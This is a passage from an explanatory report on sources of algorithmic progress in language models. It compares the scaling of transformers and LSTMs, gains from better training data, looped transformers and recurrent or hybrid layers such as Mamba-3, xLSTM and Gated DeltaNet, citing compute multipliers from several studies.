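The LSTM's exponent could well be inaccurate. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their tests, turning off dropout (a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training) lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the LSTM's gap with transformers or change its scaling slope. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam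 for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. The paper cites a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs, but also a 2022 translation study that found little difference between several architectures, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid. Estimates of the transformer's advantage around 2017 agree better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 91× at the scale of that year's models, Ho and colleagues estimated 60×, and a group at the University of Chicago estimated 20–50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. These figures make it likely that the transformer was a very large improvement, but they don't establish how large it is at 10²³ FLOP.

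### Sorting innovations by whether they need scale

The Chicago group had argued a few months earlier that the biggest advances depend on compute. Henry Josephson, one of its members, described the work in a guest essay for Epoch AI. The group called an innovation compute-dependent if it helps only at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps at small scale and keeps helping, or helps more, as models grow. They sorted innovations partly by checking whether each one appeared in both small and large published models or only in the largest.

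They also tested several innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which they classified as compute-independent, gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, gave no gain in training. They estimated a multiplier of 10–50 for the transformer itself at large scale, and concluded that compute-dependent innovations produced perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

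The experiments can't support that conclusion, because tests at one model size don't show how a gain changes with size. Josephson acknowledges that the classifications combine these tests with a reading of the literature, without experiments at several scales. Developers of large models adopted multi-query attention, for example, because memory had become a constraint, which doesn't mean that it lowers the loss more per FLOP in a large model than in a small one. FlashAttention computes attention faster without reducing the number of operations, so anything it contributed to the 3.5× was a saving in time, not FLOP.

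The two studies seem to agree that scale-dependent innovations dominate, but they define scale dependence differently. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was already at least six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and its advantage grew with more compute. Under the Chicago group's definition, that would make it compute-independent. The difference matters because an innovation that is useless in small models is hard to discover without a lot of compute, while one that gives a sixfold gain in a tiny model is easy to discover, even if getting the full benefit takes far more compute.

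### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks no realistic amount of extra compute would close the gap if Llama 2 were still trained on its old kind of data.

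He thinks the difference arose because developers moved from barely filtered web pages to text that closely matches the tasks they care about, much of it synthetic or written by paid experts. He points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenues of around $1 billion. Llama 2 might still be better at predicting text that nobody tests models on, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

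Millidge says he is arguing from experience and doesn't present detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. As a cleaner test, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with compute fixed, to see which change helps more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, comes close to this. The experimenters took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to choose text that improves models. Because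 loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 (1.51× a year) and the newer model recipe gave 3.7 (1.24× a year). The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But multiplying the two compute gains overstates the total, as it does with Gundlach and colleagues' components. The product is 44, while the measured gain from changing both was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years.

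The factor of 12 may not hold for frontier models, since filtering may help less at larger scales, as the previous section noted. This may be because a small model has less capacity to waste on bad text. The experiment also omits synthetic data and expert-written examples, so the true contribution of data could be larger. Model improvements may also matter more at scale. The experimenters think the main value of these improvements was making very large training runs possible by preventing numerical instability and memory shortages. A 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite compared web datasets at larger scales, from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The claimed gain for its own new dataset was 10×, but most of the common datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

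Whether better data can explain the headline rates depends on how researchers measured them. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate uses perplexity, another form of the loss, on standard test texts. Training on better-chosen text helps much less with predicting an ordinary web page or encyclopedia article than with answering exam questions. Data quality is therefore a poor explanation for the 22,000×, and scale-dependent algorithms are a better one. Data quality is the better explanation for Scher's 16–60×, which comes from benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025, well after the transformer and Chinchilla were introduced.

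Ho thinks both explanations are important but isn't sure that together they account for the rates of progress he believes. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or by distillation and still found very fast progress. Capabilities also improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to algorithms whose benefits depend on growing compute.

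### Adding up the parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate each source of progress separately in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He says he has no experience training language models, and most of his numbers are guesses. He agrees that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction were very important. For all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, he estimates a combined gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year. That includes up to 3× from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× from the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and about 2× from changes they didn't examine.

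One reader objected that recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many techniques that the experiments didn't test, and that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a 2× gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that later innovations are important. The paper's finding that most innovations contributed little therefore may not apply to later years.

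Byrnes puts techniques for handling long texts in a separate category, which he considers important but can't quantify. He also separates out engineering that makes better use of chips, such as FlashAttention. This can save a lot of money, but the gains can't compound forever, because a chip can't exceed its theoretical maximum speed. Chip use has changed little by this measure. According to figures a reader collected, large training runs between 2022 and 2024 achieved 38–55% of the maximum, compared with 30% for a single chip in 2019.

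Such engineering is also easy to count twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The lab might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be wrong to multiply by 1.5 as well. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4× a year includes gains like this, since over seven years it would compound to about 16,000×, far more than Byrnes can account for. But Amodei was describing the rate in 2025 and thought it had risen since 2020, so his estimate for the seven years would probably be smaller.

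As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so their product isn't evidence that the individual factors are right. But his guesses for algorithms and data are fairly close to the 3.7× and 12× in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which also starts from GPT-2's recipe and text linked from Reddit. The main discrepancy is the combined gain from algorithms and data, which is 40× in his breakdown and only about 15× in the experiment.

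## What is gained by running the same layers several times?

The extra passes in a looped transformer add computation but no parameters, so looping is an algorithmic gain only if it improves the model more than using the same FLOP to train a larger standard model, or to train one on more text. In the simplest comparisons, looping helps less. Some looped designs do beat standard transformers, with compute multipliers of about 1.1 to 1.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but most of that advantage seems to come from features other than looping.

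### How the loop works

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, start from a standard transformer with 20 layers, each with its own parameters. Their looped version with four passes handles a token as follows:

1. Two opening layers process the token once.
2. A block of four layers processes the result four times, with the same parameters each time. Each pass starts from the previous pass's output, mixed with the output of the opening layers.
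3. Two closing layers process the final result once, and the model makes its prediction.

The token goes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, as in the standard model, but the looped model stores only 2 + 4 + 2 = 8.

The saving doesn't extend to FLOP. The usual rule of 2N FLOP per token counts each parameter once, but the parameters in a shared block do their work again on every pass. With N_once parameters in the opening and closing layers, N_rec in the shared block, and r passes,

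run-time FLOP per token ≈ 2 (N_once + r N_rec)

and training costs three times as much per token. If each layer has 50 million parameters, the standard model has 1 billion and the looped model has 400 million, but both need about 2 billion FLOP per token. The looped model actually needs about 3% more, because of the mixing before each pass. That mixing is essential: when Schwethelm and colleagues removed it from a test model, the model failed to train.

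Designs differ in which layers they loop. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, set the pattern of looping a shared block between opening and closing layers. Ouro, another 2025 model, loops its entire stack. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two layouts in models that stored 28 layers and executed 112. Looping only the middle layers, rather than the whole stack, raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%, but made little difference on tests of factual knowledge.

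### What each extra pass is worth

The Chinchilla law has no place for the number of passes, so Schwethelm and colleagues added one. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes, using six compute budgets from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model executed 20 layers, so more passes meant a smaller shared block. They then fitted a single law to all the results:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

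The new exponent, φ, sets how much the repeated parameters contribute. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the second, third and fourth passes would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes make a block worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 different blocks, and eight passes make it worth about 2.6.

In the 20-layer example, the four opening and closing layers count in full and the four shared layers count as about 7.6, for a total of 11.6 layers' worth of parameters, or 58% of the standard model's 20. The looped model stores 410 million parameters, including the mixing step. It reaches the same loss as a 580-million-parameter standard model trained on the same amount of text, but takes as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter one.

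Under this law, the 580-million-parameter model reaches the same loss as the looped model with 58% of the training compute, and the ratio is the same for models of every size. Looping with four passes therefore has a compute multiplier of about 0.58 at any budget, compared with about 0.75 for two passes and about 0.45 for eight. In the terms of the earlier section on fixed multiples, this kind of looping behaves like losing a constant fraction of compute.

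The result held up well in further tests. The 95% confidence interval for φ was 0.41 to 0.53, and separate fits to the smaller and larger budgets gave 0.44 and 0.49. The estimate barely changed with models of 18 and 24 executed layers. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one standard and one four-pass model with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 20 times their largest earlier budget. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 found at smaller scales.

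But φ depends on how the developer builds and trains the loop, and two common changes moved it in opposite directions.

The first was truncated backpropagation, in which training runs the backward pass through only the last half of the loops. This saves roughly 30% of the training FLOP per token, so the developer can train on more text with the same compute. The loss went down, but φ fell from 0.45 (the baseline for this test) to 0.38, probably because the early passes no longer got a direct training signal. This is still an improvement in terms of training compute, because with four passes the saving per token outweighs the weaker loops, and the implied multiplier rises to a little over 0.7. However, the best model for a given budget becomes wider, so it takes more compute to run.

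The second change was hyperconnections, which let the model carry two parallel versions of its internal state between passes and learn how to mix them. These raised φ to 0.65, which implies a multiplier of about 0.69 for four passes. Some two-pass models matched or beat the standard transformer, but Schwethelm and colleagues didn't give the standard transformer hyperconnections. They expect doing so would make only a modest difference.

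### Looped designs that beat standard transformers

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, got a more favourable result by increasing the number of passes partway through training. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a model may be unable to use much depth early on. Their models started with two passes through the middle layers and switched to four between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. In one version the passes shared their weights, as in an ordinary looped transformer, while in the other each pass had its own copy of the weights, which could then diverge.

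These models also had a "boundary operator" (the paper's term). In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, which grows with depth, so later layers change it proportionally less. The boundary operator rescales the total and adds back the output of the opening layers. A transformer can use this operator without looping.

The table shows compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer without the operator. Three of the figures are calculated from ratios in the paper: both figures for two shared passes, and the smaller-scale figure for growth with shared weights.

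| Design | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator, no looping | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator and two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth from two to four passes, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator and growth from two to four passes, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The headline multiplier for looping is 1.36, but most of it comes from the boundary operator. Adding two shared passes to a model that already has the operator gains almost nothing. Growing the number of passes helps, but it helps more when the passes don't share weights. Compared with a standard transformer that has the operator, the multiplier for growing the number of passes with shared weights would be only about 1.09.

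All the multipliers rise with scale, as they would with a steeper scaling exponent. To check this, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth and separate weights, using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in their fits. The loss came out slightly below their forecast. They estimate a multiplier of 1.8 at that scale and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures rely on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, and the second is for a budget far beyond the data. They also report that the model used about 20 times less compute to match a version of GPT-3. That difference partly reflects six years of improvements in training data, so it is weak evidence about growth, and the model didn't share weights between passes.

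The exponent is easy to get wrong if a design is trained with unsuitable settings. When the team trained the model with the boundary operator using the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared, so earlier researchers might have missed real gains. A badly tuned standard transformer could also exaggerate a new design's scaling advantage, although here the team tuned each design separately.

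Looping was much more useful when the models had to reuse their training text. In a small experiment, the team trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens. The best number of passes through the layers rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Looped models matched the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer with 2.2 times less compute. This is probably because overfitting (memorising the training text instead of learning general patterns) depends on how many parameters a model stores, and looping adds depth without adding parameters. Looping could matter more if developers run short of good text, but 100 million tokens is a tiny dataset by current standards.

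Looping a dense transformer while keeping FLOP constant means storing fewer parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can avoid this by adding experts, since each token uses only a few of them. *SMELT* (2026) describes a recipe for such models that runs the middle half of the layers twice, which takes one model from 12 executed layers to 18. *SMELT* offsets the extra compute by narrowing that model from 1,280 numbers per token to 1,056, then restores the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. FLOP per token, total parameters and the memory needed for earlier tokens all stayed within 4% of the original.

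The researchers trained 16 pairs of looped and standard models, with up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. On these fits, looping saved 6.8–10.0% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 14.7–18.0% at 10²¹, depending on how sparse the model was. These savings are equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.07–1.11 and 1.17–1.22. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval of 4% to 14% for the saving in the sparsest models at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, beyond their data, they project savings of about 20–24%, but two of the three intervals extend to zero.

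A third or fourth pass made the results worse than two, because the network had to become even narrower to pay for it.

### Repetition or depth?

SMELT's looped models execute more layers than the standard models they beat, but they are also narrower, have smaller experts, and halve the contribution of each repeated layer. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these changes produced the gain. They rebuilt one of the smaller SMELT models, making the changes one at a time and adding repetition last. The model just before that last step had 18 executed layers, each with its own parameters, and half as many experts in each middle layer to keep the total number of parameters constant.

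With AdamW, the optimiser in the SMELT experiments, the full recipe lowered the loss by 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. (One thousandth is about 0.1% of the loss.) The deeper, narrower shape accounted for 4.5 thousandths, and the arrangement of experts and the halved contributions for another 2.6. Repeating the layers then raised the loss by 0.7, which was within the noise. Tian and colleagues proved that halving a layer's contribution is equivalent to changing its optimiser settings, mainly by lowering that layer's learning rate. With Muon, a newer optimiser, that part of the gain disappeared. Switching the standard model from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss by 23.6, almost four times as much as the whole looped recipe.

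They also tested looping as a way to spend extra compute. Running the middle layers of a standard model a second time used 31% more compute and lowered the loss by 11.5 with Muon. A deeper model with the same compute and parameters, but without repetition, lowered it by 10.4. Training the original model on 31% more text would have lowered it by an estimated 13.4, so in this case the developer would have done at least as well without changing the architecture.

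The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare looping with different things.

| Study | Standard model in the comparison | Compute multiplier for looping |
|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Dense, same depth, more parameters | 0.75 for two passes, 0.58 for four |
| Chen, Vegesna and colleagues | Dense, shallower for its width, no boundary operator | 1.36 at 10²⁰ FLOP, with growth |
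| *SMELT* | Mixture-of-experts, shallower, same parameters | 1.07–1.11 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.17–1.22 at 10²¹ |
| Tian and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts, same depth, same parameters | About 1, below 10²⁰ FLOP |

Looped models do no better than standard models of the same depth, and they do worse if they also store fewer parameters. They do better when the standard model is shallower or lacks some other improvement. A fifth study, Parcae (2026), found that looped models had a lower loss than standard models with the same number of parameters. But the looped models used more FLOP per token, so this result doesn't show that looping saves compute.

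The share of layers that a model repeats matters too. Schwethelm and colleagues' two-pass models repeat 8 of their 12 stored layers, while the smallest models in Chen, Vegesna and colleagues' study repeat only 3 of 8. With φ at 0.46, sharing weights in a model of that shape should give a multiplier of 0.83 compared with using separate weights. The measured multiplier was about 0.93, which would need a φ of around 0.8, so the smaller loop explains only part of the difference between the two studies. The boundary operator may explain some of the rest, as hyperconnections also raised φ, but nobody has tested this directly.

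It is harder to explain why only the looped model benefited from extra depth in the SMELT experiments, where a standard model with 18 layers did worse than one with 12. The researchers suggest that shared layers may be easier to train. But Tian and colleagues found that 18 layers did better than 12 without looping. They used different data, a different learning-rate schedule and much less text per parameter, and they don't know which of these explains the different result.

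The effect of repetition at larger scales is also unclear. Tian and colleagues' largest run with a matching unlooped model used 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is below the smallest budget at which the SMELT researchers report a saving. If the benefit of repetition grows with compute, Tian and colleagues could have missed it. Repetition lowered the loss by 1.3 in their larger model with Muon, which is a slight hint of such growth, but the difference was within the noise. Their result is good evidence that the other changes explain the gain at small scale, but it doesn't settle whether those changes explain the 14.7–18.0% saving at 10²¹ FLOP.

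### Diminishing returns to more passes

In Schwethelm and colleagues' law, a block's worth keeps growing as the number of passes increases, only more and more slowly. They describe this as an approximation for the range they tested. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a study from Meta, propose a law in which the benefit approaches a ceiling:

N_eff = N + κ₁ N_loop (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

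N_eff is the number of parameters a standard model would need to reach the same loss on the same text. N is the number of parameters the looped model uses, N_loop is the number in its shared block, and R is the number of passes through that block. The second term is zero with one pass. As R grows, the term approaches κ₁ N_loop, and κ₂ sets how quickly.

They fitted both versions of the law to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss with sixteen. The typical error was 0.009 for the version with a ceiling and 0.031 for the one without. This is fairly strong evidence that the returns level off within the range a developer might use.

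The ceiling is higher in mixture-of-experts models, and reaching it takes more passes. These models can send a token to different experts on each pass, so a repeated layer behaves more like a new one than it does in a dense model, which applies the same parameters every time.

The Meta law also makes it clearer when looping is worthwhile. With 5 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute and 3 GB of memory for the weights, the best design it predicts has 1.0 billion active parameters (the ones each token uses) and two passes. With 10 GB, the best design has 1.6 billion active parameters, more experts and no looping. This suggests that looping is mainly a substitute for memory, so it would be valuable on a phone but would add little to a forecast in which training compute is the limiting factor.

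### Stored knowledge and reasoning

The evidence for looping is stronger on reasoning tests than on loss. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues that compared looped and standard models with equal compute. The looped models had a higher loss and remembered fewer facts, but they matched or beat the standard models on reasoning tasks.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on its Ouro models. In controlled experiments, looped and standard models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so repeating the layers didn't let a model store more. It did make the model much better at using what it had stored, for example in questions that require combining several facts. This makes sense, because a fact has to be stored somewhere in the parameters, while combining facts takes several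 steps, which the extra passes provide.

The larger comparison from Huang and colleagues shows the same pattern. They trained a looped model that stores 730 million parameters and executes 112 layers. They compared it with two standard models, one of the same stored size and one with 2.9 billion parameters and 112 layers. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two standard models the looped model closed.

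| Test | Standard, 730M | Looped, 730M | Standard, 2.9B | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 21.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% | 35% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 81% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |

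The looped model gets nearly all of the benefit of the larger model on GSM8K but only a quarter of it on TriviaQA. However, training it takes about as much compute as training the 2.9-billion-parameter model, which still scores higher on every test. The experiment therefore shows that looping wastes much less compute on some tasks than on others, but not that it saves compute, even on reasoning.

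Mixture-of-experts models did better. Huang and colleagues compared a looped model that stored 8 billion parameters with a standard one that stored four times as many. Both used the same training and run-time FLOP. The looped model tied on MATH500 and scored higher on DROP and GSM8K, so the compute multiplier would be above 1 for those last two tests.

The Meta researchers made a similar comparison with more training compute, about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per model. The looped model had 0.3 billion active parameters and the standard one 0.6 billion. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5% on GSM8K, against 42.9% for the standard model, and was slightly ahead on another reasoning test. But it scored only 27.1% on TriviaQA, against 39.8% for the standard model, and its average over 14 tests was 3.5 points lower.

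Results from smaller models are less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues could not find a reliable difference on arithmetic problems or simple reasoning puzzles, even in their largest pair of models, so their experiments don't confirm that looping helps with reasoning. They found a φ of 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension, both better than the 0.46 they found for loss. Looping therefore hurts performance on both kinds of question less than one would expect from the loss, though it does hurt factual recall more than reading comprehension.

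SMELT's looped models have as many parameters as their standard counterparts, and at the largest size they did better on both world knowledge and symbolic problems. This fits the view that when looped models are weak on facts, the weakness comes from having fewer parameters, not from the repetition itself. The benchmark scores of SMELT's looped models also improved by more than their lower loss would predict.

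### The cost of running a looped model

How efficient a looped model is to run depends on what it is compared with. It needs about the same FLOP per token as a standard model of the same depth and width, but less memory for its weights. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues, looping a 20-layer model eight times reduces the size of its weights from 2.55 GB to 0.98 GB and adds less than 5% to the FLOP.

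An eight-pass model needs 6.4 times as many FLOP per token as a standard model that stores the same number of parameters. It also needs 6.6 times as much memory for its key-value cache, which holds the results of attention for earlier tokens. Each pass needs its own cache because the same layer computes something different each time. An 80 GB chip could serve 105 conversations of 4,000 tokens at once with the standard model, but only 16 with the looped one.

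For a developer, the fairest comparison is probably between models that perform equally well. Schwethelm and colleagues' 410-million-parameter looped model has the same loss as a 580-million-parameter standard model but needs about 1.7 times as many FLOP to produce each token. In the Meta comparison, the looped model needed about 1.5 times as much run-time compute as the standard model to match it on reasoning.

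The same applies to Ouro. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter models perform about as well as standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But Ouro runs each token through the whole network four times, which uses the equivalent of 5.6 or 10.4 billion parameters, more than the standard models use. The Ouro and standard models were also trained on different data. The claimed two- to threefold gain is in parameters, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a compute multiplier in a forecast.

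A looped model could save run-time compute by using fewer passes for easy tokens. Ouro has an exit gate, which estimates after each pass whether the model should stop. Training needs a term that rewards using different numbers of passes, because otherwise the gate learns to use the maximum every time. Stopping early is awkward in practice because chips are most efficient when they process many tokens in step, and these tokens would finish at different times.

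Running more passes than the model used in training doesn't seem to help much. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, the Parcae researchers found that the benefit levels off at around the average number of passes in training, and Ouro's developers found no gain beyond the trained depth either. Changing the number of passes at run time therefore trades quality for speed, up to a limit that the developer sets during training. The Meta model's average score, for example, rose from 36.6 with one pass to 46.9 with five.

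### Scale and use by developers

Looped models have been trained at fairly large scale, but controlled comparisons have been smaller. Ouro's training used 7.7 trillion tokens. If every token went through four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model took roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than GPT-3. There is no equally large standard model trained on the same data to compare it with. Among the comparisons here with matched training compute, Meta's is the largest, at about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. SMELT has the most stored parameters, at 54 billion. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues put a modern pre-training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, several hundred times more than the Meta comparison.

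At least one major developer has reported using looping. According to Tian and colleagues, the developers of GLM-5.4, a Chinese model, looped part of the network after its initial pre-training and reported better results with the same number of parameters and about 10% more training compute. The developers also noted that models looped from the start still do worse than standard ones at equal pre-training compute, which agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues' result. Researchers at ByteDance and Meta have published several of the studies above, but those papers don't show that either company uses looping in its main models.

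## What is gained by recurrence along the text?

The clearest benefit of carrying a state from token to token is that the compute needed to process each new token no longer grows with the length of the text. Designs that mix recurrence with some attention also seem to train more efficiently, with a compute multiplier of about 1.5 in the largest controlled comparison. In a more radical version, the model reasons by using its own internal vector, instead of a written word, as its next input. Researchers have mostly tested this version on small models, and it is much harder to train in parallel.

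### Attention and the fixed-size state

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. The layer compares a new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query best. It must keep every earlier key and value in memory, and each new token requires more comparisons than the last. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total computation attention requires.

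A recurrent layer replaces this growing list with a state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba, linear attention, and modern versions of the LSTM all do this, but they update the state differently. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the rule for an earlier design, Mamba-2. In attention's terms, it is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + γ_t v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

S_t, a grid of numbers, is the state after token t. q_t, k_t and v_t are the token's query, key and value, and y_t is the layer's output. α_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state is kept, while γ_t sets how strongly the new token affects the state. The product v_t k_tᵀ stores the value under its key. Multiplying the state by a query gives a sum of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query and how much they have decayed. This resembles attention, but takes the same amount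 of computation at every position.

Gated DeltaNet, a layer used in several recent models, also erases some of what the state holds under a key before writing the new value. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of this layer and an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows what each layer needs to process one more token, calculated from these dimensions and excluding the work that involves its parameters.

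| Text so far | Attention: FLOP | Attention: memory | Gated DeltaNet: FLOP | Gated DeltaNet: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 67 million | 64 MiB | 4 million | 1 MiB |
| 32,768 tokens | 537 million | 512 MiB | 4 million | 1 MiB |

If the model has 32 such layers, its parameters require about 14 billion FLOP per token at any text length. Attention adds about 15% to this at 4,096 tokens and about 120% at 32,768. Replacing attention therefore saves little compute on short texts and a lot on long ones.

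### Limited recall

A fixed-size state can't store everything. In Merrill and colleagues' model, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 separate memories, whose keys each consist of 96 numbers. At most 96 such keys can be fully distinct (at right angles to one another), so the stored values start to interfere with one another in a longer text.

Merrill and colleagues tested small models on looking up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would get 50%. A transformer stayed near 100%, and so did a hybrid model with both recurrent and attention layers.

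Larger models show the same weakness. Lahoti and colleagues trained several 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens. On FDA, a test of extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 58.4%, the basic version of Mamba-3 scored 23.4%, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9%. The gap was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the transformer scored 67.5% and Mamba-3 scored 64.5%. Lahoti and colleagues predict that developers will mostly use recurrent layers in hybrids, as Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, have already done at scale.

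### Training efficiency

The largest set of experiments on purely recurrent models comes from Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM, had a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget. By contrast, the old LSTM needed many times more compute than a transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

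However, the comparison measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the xLSTM is worse at recall. The transformer followed the dense design of Llama 2, from 2023. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that publishes xLSTM software.

When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had nearly the same loss. The xLSTM did better because its layers use less compute, which left enough for a larger model. If this is the whole explanation, the advantage should grow as texts get longer and shrink as models get wider, since attention in wider models takes a smaller share of the FLOP. The experiments support the prediction about longer texts. As the training texts grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became much smaller, while the best xLSTM barely changed in size.

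Lahoti and colleagues found a smaller gain with shorter texts of about 2,000 tokens. The basic version of Mamba-3 had a loss 0.012 to 0.018 lower than the transformer's at each of four sizes from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Judging from how the transformer's loss fell with size, the largest transformer would have needed roughly 10% more parameters to match Mamba-3's loss, a multiplier of about 1.1.

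The best evidence on hybrids comes from Merrill and colleagues, most of whom work at Ai2. They took the institute's Olmo 3 model and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The original and the hybrid both have 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to compute multipliers of 1.5 and 2.0.

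This comparison uses only one pair of training runs, and a few training settings differed between them. The layers that the hybrid replaced already used a kind of attention that needs less compute than full attention and looks back at most 4,096 tokens. The multipliers therefore measure the gain over a particular modern transformer, not over one with full attention in every layer.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid with full attention. The hybrid, from Moonshot AI, has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three of every four layers use a variant of Gated DeltaNet in which each part of the state decays at its own rate. After identical training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the full-attention model scored 47.2%. A hybrid with ordinary Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9% and did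 slightly worse than full attention on school mathematics. Most of the gain on MMLU-Pro therefore seems to come from the new update rule rather than from adding recurrence.

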